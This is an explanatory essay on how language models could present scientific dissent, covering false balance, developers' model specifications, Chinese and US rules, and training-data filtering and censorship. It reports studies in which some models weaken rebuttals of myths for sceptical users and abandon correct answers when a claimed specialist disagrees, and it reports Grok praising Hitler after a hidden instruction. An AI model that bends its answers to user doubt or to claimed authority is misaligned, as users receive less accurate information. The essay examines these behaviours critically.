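The simplest rule is to state only the scientific consensus. The consensus is usually right, and most people who ask about a medicine want advice they can act on. But the rule doesn't cover questions without a consensus, such as the origin of COVID-19.

Wikipedia's editors follow a rule of due weight, which means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, said in 2003 that editors should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. He said a view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in a side article, whether or not it is true. Editors can leave out a view that may be true because they summarise what others have published and do not try to settle disputes.

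Another option is for the model to give every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), after the Overton window, the range of opinions people in a society treat as acceptable. Overton pluralism is a form of epistemic pluralism, the view that several reasoned positions should stay available while a question is unsettled.

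Finally, a model could judge the evidence directly and report its conclusion, even when that conflicts with an official body.

The table shows how a model might have answered "What causes stomach ulcers?" at the end of 1984 under each rule. The answers are invented, but the findings in them are real.

| Rule | Possible answer in 1984 |
|---|---|
| State the consensus | Ulcers come from too much stomach acid, often because of stress. Medicines that reduce acid heal them. |
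| Due weight | The same, plus a sentence on two doctors in Perth who suspect a bacterium. An editor who counted them as a tiny minority would leave the sentence out. |
| Every reasonable answer | Acid, stress, smoking, heredity and bacteria each get a short explanation. |
| Judge the evidence | Reducing acid heals ulcers, but they often return. In one study, all 13 patients with an ulcer in the duodenum carried a certain bacterium. This does not prove that it causes ulcers, but a trial of antibiotics would help to settle the matter. |

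The last answer looks best in hindsight, and it is the only one that would have shown a researcher which experiment to run. It is also the riskiest, because the model can't simply follow the specialists and has to weigh the evidence well itself. Around 1930, a model that relied on Edward Rosenow's published experiments might have advised ulcer patients to have their teeth pulled.

A model that gives every reasonable answer needs a test of what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The four papers that attribute a disease to infection could qualify because of their evidence, but the claim that vaccines cause autism could also qualify, because many people believe it despite the evidence. A developer who applied this rule to science would probably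 have to drop the popularity test, and would then still need somebody to weigh the evidence.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also describes steerable and distributional pluralism. A steerable model can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user chooses, for instance by explaining ulcers as Barry Marshall would have. This helps only users who already know whose view to ask for. A distributional model varies its answers to match how opinion divides in some population. If 2% of specialists had favoured the bacterial explanation in 1984, the model would have given only that explanation to two of every 100 users and never mentioned it to the rest. That may suit a simulated opinion survey, but it would be a poor way to inform patients.

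*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whether success is defined by the judgements of the whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. The survey identifies Overton pluralism within a chosen group as an opportunity for new research. An example would be a fair account of the range of opinion among gastroenterologists.

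Most work on methods for presenting several perspectives concerns moral and political values, where there may be no correct answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with models of particular communities and used another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to present several perspectives on its own. For scientific questions, a developer would also have to teach the model how strong the evidence for each perspective is.

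### False balance

The main objection to including minority views is false balance, which means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equally credible. Much of the evidence comes from journalism. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain all of it, although climate scientists were far less divided.

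Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) assigned 327 people to read different articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read an article with claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism than those who read only the case against a link. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided.

Stating the level of agreement does not fully solve the problem. In experiments Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. A model could therefore mislead readers by giving each side one paragraph, even after reporting that 97% of specialists reject a claim.

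Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that a statement about the weight of the evidence can reduce the effect of false balance on beliefs about climate change. This supports having the model put such a statement first and keep the minority view shorter, at least until the user asks for more.

These experiments used topics with a well-founded consensus, so moving readers away from it counted as harm. In 1984, the same shift would have helped readers if it had made them less certain that stress caused ulcers. The findings show that presentation changes what people believe, but a developer still has to decide how confident readers ought to be.

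For the opening example, a reasonable short answer might be that nearly all specialists attribute the disease to stress and diet, but a small group of doctors suspects an infection. It could then give the group's best evidence, the main objection to it, and the test that would settle the question. If the user only wanted to know which treatment to take, the answer could leave most of this out.

A developer who fine-tuned a model on answers that present dissenting views would also need to include settled questions. If every example ended with a dissenting view, the model might learn to add one to an answer about the shape of the Earth, much as narrow fine-tuning on falsehoods affected answers on unrelated subjects.

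### How models handle doubt and disagreement

Fine-tuning often rewards answers that please the user, so a model might drift towards false balance when a user expresses doubt. Cheon (2026) tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* by collecting 135,000 responses from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). The prompts covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact and others asserted a common myth, and the user's attitude ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical.

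None of the models presented a false balance on climate change in reply to a single message. Llama used language asserting the consensus nearly three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen used somewhat more of this language but softened its tone, and Mistral hardly changed. Cheon also trained programs to tell sceptical prompts from neutral ones using only the models' internal calculations. The programs succeeded every time with Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time with Mistral. Mistral may therefore have seemed steady because it barely detected the user's scepticism.

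More worryingly, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths grew weaker when users became more sceptical, although its rebuttals of climate myths grew stronger. Qwen showed no such reversal. In longer conversations about climate change, with five increasingly sceptical messages, Llama stated the facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in its average score.

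Most of the single-message results come from counting words and phrases, and the three models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Cheon also studied only subjects on which the consensus is right. Even on those subjects, Llama's response to sceptics is not ideal, because a user's doubt is not evidence for or against the consensus. A model that asserts the consensus more strongly when a user doubts it might do the same when the consensus is wrong.

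Models also leave out disagreement when nobody is pressing them. *ConflictScore* includes a test on 100 contentious questions, using web pages that give conflicting answers. It counts a claim in a model's answer as conflicted if one page supports it and another contradicts it. A claim that acknowledges both sides isn't counted as conflicted, because pages on either side support part of it. On average, between 50% and 56% of the claims in an answer were conflicted. Asking GPT-5.4 Mini for a balanced answer reduced its share only from 51.3% to 50.4%. With a stronger request, Qwen3-32B's share was slightly higher than with no request.

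A model that presents minority views well must also respond sensibly when an expert disagrees with it. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes/no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to determine the answer. After a model answered, they told it, without giving a reason, that another assistant disagreed, and sometimes described that assistant as a specialist.

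Changing an answer is useful only if the model changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and h the share of right answers that it changes. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

This is positive only if b ÷ h is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and then changes 10% of its right answers. It loses 90 correct answers, so its score rises only if it also fixes more than 90 of its 100 mistakes.

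All five models lost accuracy after the specialist disagreed, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers, compared with 10.0% when the disagreeing assistant had no title. The effect of the title varied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate when the disagreeing assistant had a title than when it was anonymous. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough about changing its answers that its accuracy did not fall.

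Tang and Lin also attributed the same two-sentence argument to an anonymous source and to a specialist. Three commercial models still reversed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often for the specialist. An attacker can claim a title as easily as a real expert can, so a model should respond mainly to the evidence offered. A prompt that told models to base revisions on evidence cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 when the source gave only an answer, but it helped less when the source added an argument.

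Asking a second chatbot may not reveal a view that the first one omitted. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Dustin Wright and colleagues compared the claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. The range was wider for newer models, for smaller models, and for models with access to search results. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

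Fine-tuning may be part of the cause. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard fine-tuning methods make a model's answers less representative of the range of human opinion. A model could therefore learn a minority scientific view from the corpus yet hardly ever include it in its answers.

### What developers instruct

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. In the first draft, from May 2024, OpenAI told models not to try to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the recommended reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

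OpenAI had replaced that advice by February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) emphasises the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. In the revised text, OpenAI asked models to be objective by default and to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, which is close to Wikipedia's principle of due weight.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's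 ability to understand and choose for themselves. These definitions are broad enough to fit any of the four rules.

How a model handles a difficult case, such as a scientific dispute with four dissenting papers, therefore depends heavily on the examples that accompany the values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

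OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Companies that build products on an OpenAI model can override many of its defaults, but not the fixed rules at the top. Users can override other defaults, and context alone can override the weakest ones. OpenAI also promised to be open about significant changes it makes to its models because of local laws, and acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

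Anthropic published a new version of its equivalent document for the Claude models, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. Under this constitution, Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should also give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Of the published texts, this one comes closest to having the model judge the evidence directly.

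Such an instruction would have been useful in March 2020, when the World Health Organization denied that COVID-19 was airborne, and again after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. But it could do harm if a model trusted its own judgement too much. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident when it estimated its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures, and nobody has shown that Claude or any other model judges unsettled science well. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

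In a June 2025 post, Elon Musk announced a more radical plan for xAI to use a new version of its chatbot, Grok, to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He did not explain in the post how Grok would determine what counts as an error.

Under this plan, a model's judgement would affect the training text as well as the answers. If the first model wrongly classified a theory as false, it could remove the theory from every document that mentioned it. The next model would then learn from a corpus with the same mistake throughout, and models learn consistent mistakes most easily. Rewriting also leaves less evidence than deletion, because an altered paper may look complete. A developer who kept the originals could still compare the two versions.

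### Truthfulness standards and their capture

Outside institutions could set standards for models so that developers don't have to decide alone. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that institutions evaluate AI systems before and after release, and that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have detected this.

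This standard applies to what a system states, so nobody has to prove that it intended to deceive. It also favours careful wording. In 1984, evaluators would probably have classed "Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" as a negligent falsehood, though it was true. But they would have had no reason to object to a report that two doctors had found bacteria in all 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer. A model could therefore describe dissent under this standard as long as it attributed the claim and did not overstate the evidence.

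The result then depends on the evaluators. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. An evaluator could censor one side without banning a subject, by classifying that side's ordinary claims as negligent and the other side's as acceptable. Developers would then train their models to pass the evaluation.

Ball and Hackemann argue that the technical methods carry the same danger. A method that removes bomb-making instructions from a model can also remove a massacre from its account of history. They compare three places where someone could intervene.

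| Where the control acts | What it requires | Depth of the change | Reported political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The whole training pipeline and great computing power | Fundamental | Chinese developers filter text using lists of banned keywords |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters and moderate to high computing power | Lasting, but further training can undo it | Chinese developers prepare sets of questions that a model must refuse |
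| Hidden instructions and output filters | Access to the running system | Superficial | The Chinese model Yi-Large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Grok also shows how quickly hidden instructions can change a model's behavior. Ball and Hackemann report that its tone changed soon after Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led it to praise Hitler. Users noticed, and xAI could withdraw the instruction. Filtering pretraining data takes much more effort, but it would be harder for outsiders to detect and for the developer to reverse.

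They define misuse as a violation of internationally recognised human rights, or control that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users. This covers a government that hides a massacre, but not a panel of gastroenterologists who sincerely approve a filter that removes a correct theory. Preventing misuse would therefore not be enough to protect scientific dissent.

Ball and Hackemann note that American law might protect a private company that manipulates its own model. They acknowledge why some people would call the risk exaggerated: a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China does, and courts in democracies protect free speech. They also oppose stopping this research altogether, because safeguards also prevent serious harm. A libertarian might want to stop it on the grounds that nobody expects Microsoft to check what people write in Word.

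### Government rules on what models say

China regulates both AI models' answers and their training data. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data from lawful sources and to improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Ball and Hackemann report that the measures also require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image.

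A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers must assess a source before collecting text from it, and should not use it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The standard's list of such content begins with violations of socialist core values. A developer following the standard could therefore exclude an entire university website, including its pages about stomach ulcers, because 6% of its pages criticised the government.

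Providers also test the finished model. According to reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the regulator expects 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and a separate set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The effects reach models that Chinese law does not cover. Researchers have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship has shaped the Chinese text they were trained on. A developer who refuses to filter training data will still inherit the censorship that occurred before the text was collected.

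The United States has taken a narrower approach. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that covers only the language models federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", which includes prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not promote.

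The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies must ask vendors for a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and for basic documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They can ask for more about training and testing when the use calls for it, but should avoid demanding highly sensitive technical data, such as a model's parameters.

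In theory, the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is good for scientific dissent, but the government, as the customer, can influence what counts as true. For example, an official could in principle cite the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism to report a model as untruthful for giving the scientific consensus. The order does not require agencies to use that page as a reference, but a company that wants government contracts may try to guess what officials would object to and adjust its model to avoid it. It may also change the model it sells to everyone else, because maintaining two versions costs more.

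Both governments' rules refer to truth and objectivity, so the wording alone does not show whether a rule protects inquiry. The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public and have the force of law. An American company that does not sell to the government can ignore the order, and its users can read the order, criticise it and challenge it in court.

### The case for filtering, and checks on those who do it

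Developers still have good reasons to filter. False medical claims injure people, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that removing text about biological weapons works better than adding safeguards later. Publishers and librarians also choose what to include. An unfiltered corpus is not neutral either, because it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most text, such as the Pravda network or the writer of two thousand drug articles.

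Outsiders should be able to find and correct a developer's mistakes, and one way to enable this is to publish the filtering criteria. The Allen Institute for AI described its filters in detail, so outsiders know that it removed examples reflecting "Chinese political values". Publication also helps a poisoner, who can adjust an article until it passes. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the reasons for removal but keeping exact thresholds and keyword lists private, or releasing them after a delay.

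The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but it reveals little about what developers filtered out. A list of removed sources, with reasons, would be more useful for protecting dissent.

An outside audit could check whether the filter does what the developer claims. Auditors would do better to run selected papers through the filter, as in the historical test described earlier, than to rely on random sampling. If a filter removed 100 million documents, of which 1,000 were sincere scientific dissent, a random sample of 10,000 removed documents would have only about a 10% chance of including any of that dissent.

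Auditors can also test a model without the developer's cooperation. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that cover many countries, because existing bias tests typically stay within particular countries and focus on the left-right divide. Auditors could run similar tests for science by asking a model for the main dissenting arguments in a few hundred disputes. The answers would show that an argument was missing, but not whether a filter had removed it or the model had failed to learn it.

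An appeals process would let authors ask a developer to reconsider removing their work from the training data. Authors would need a public tool to find out whether their work had been removed. Cranks and poisoners would also appeal, perhaps more often than busy scientists, and they could use a language model to write two thousand appeals as easily as they write articles. Requiring an identifiable author and original data would keep the number of appeals manageable, but it would exclude dissenters who have good reason to stay anonymous.

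Social media provides a partial precedent. In April 2023 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, recommended that the company reassess each of the about 80 COVID-19 claims it was removing. A regular review like this does not depend on an author's complaint. It would affect a training corpus more slowly, since a reinstated paper cannot influence a model until the next round of training, but a chatbot could find the paper through search in the meantime.

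The public could also help set the rules. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the company used to write 75 principles. One was that the model should prefer the most reliable and truthful answer. People can easily agree on that, but a curator cannot use it to decide what to do with a particular paper, and a vote on the paper would favour the majority view.

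Competition between models offers a different protection, because it doesn't require anyone to choose the right filter. Ball and Hackemann favour it for this reason and compare it to a varied press. Suppose that each of five developers has a 50% chance of removing the four papers on the infection. The chance that all five will remove them is about 3% if they decide independently, but 50% if they all use the same filter.

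In practice, developers' decisions are far from independent. Most start from the same web archive, many use similar filters, and their models give similar answers. A few companies in the United States and China dominate the market, partly because training a leading model is expensive. Users may also prefer a model that agrees with them, in which case competition would produce a variety of models without helping anyone discover unfamiliar arguments.

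Open models make it easier to depart from the original developer's choices, since a university can fine-tune one to describe scientific disputes more fully. But the university cannot easily restore literature that the developer filtered out, because it would need the missing text. Where copyright allows, developers could deposit the scientific papers they remove in a public archive, with the reason for each removal. Other groups could then train models on the papers or make them searchable, though poisoners could also see which of their papers were removed.
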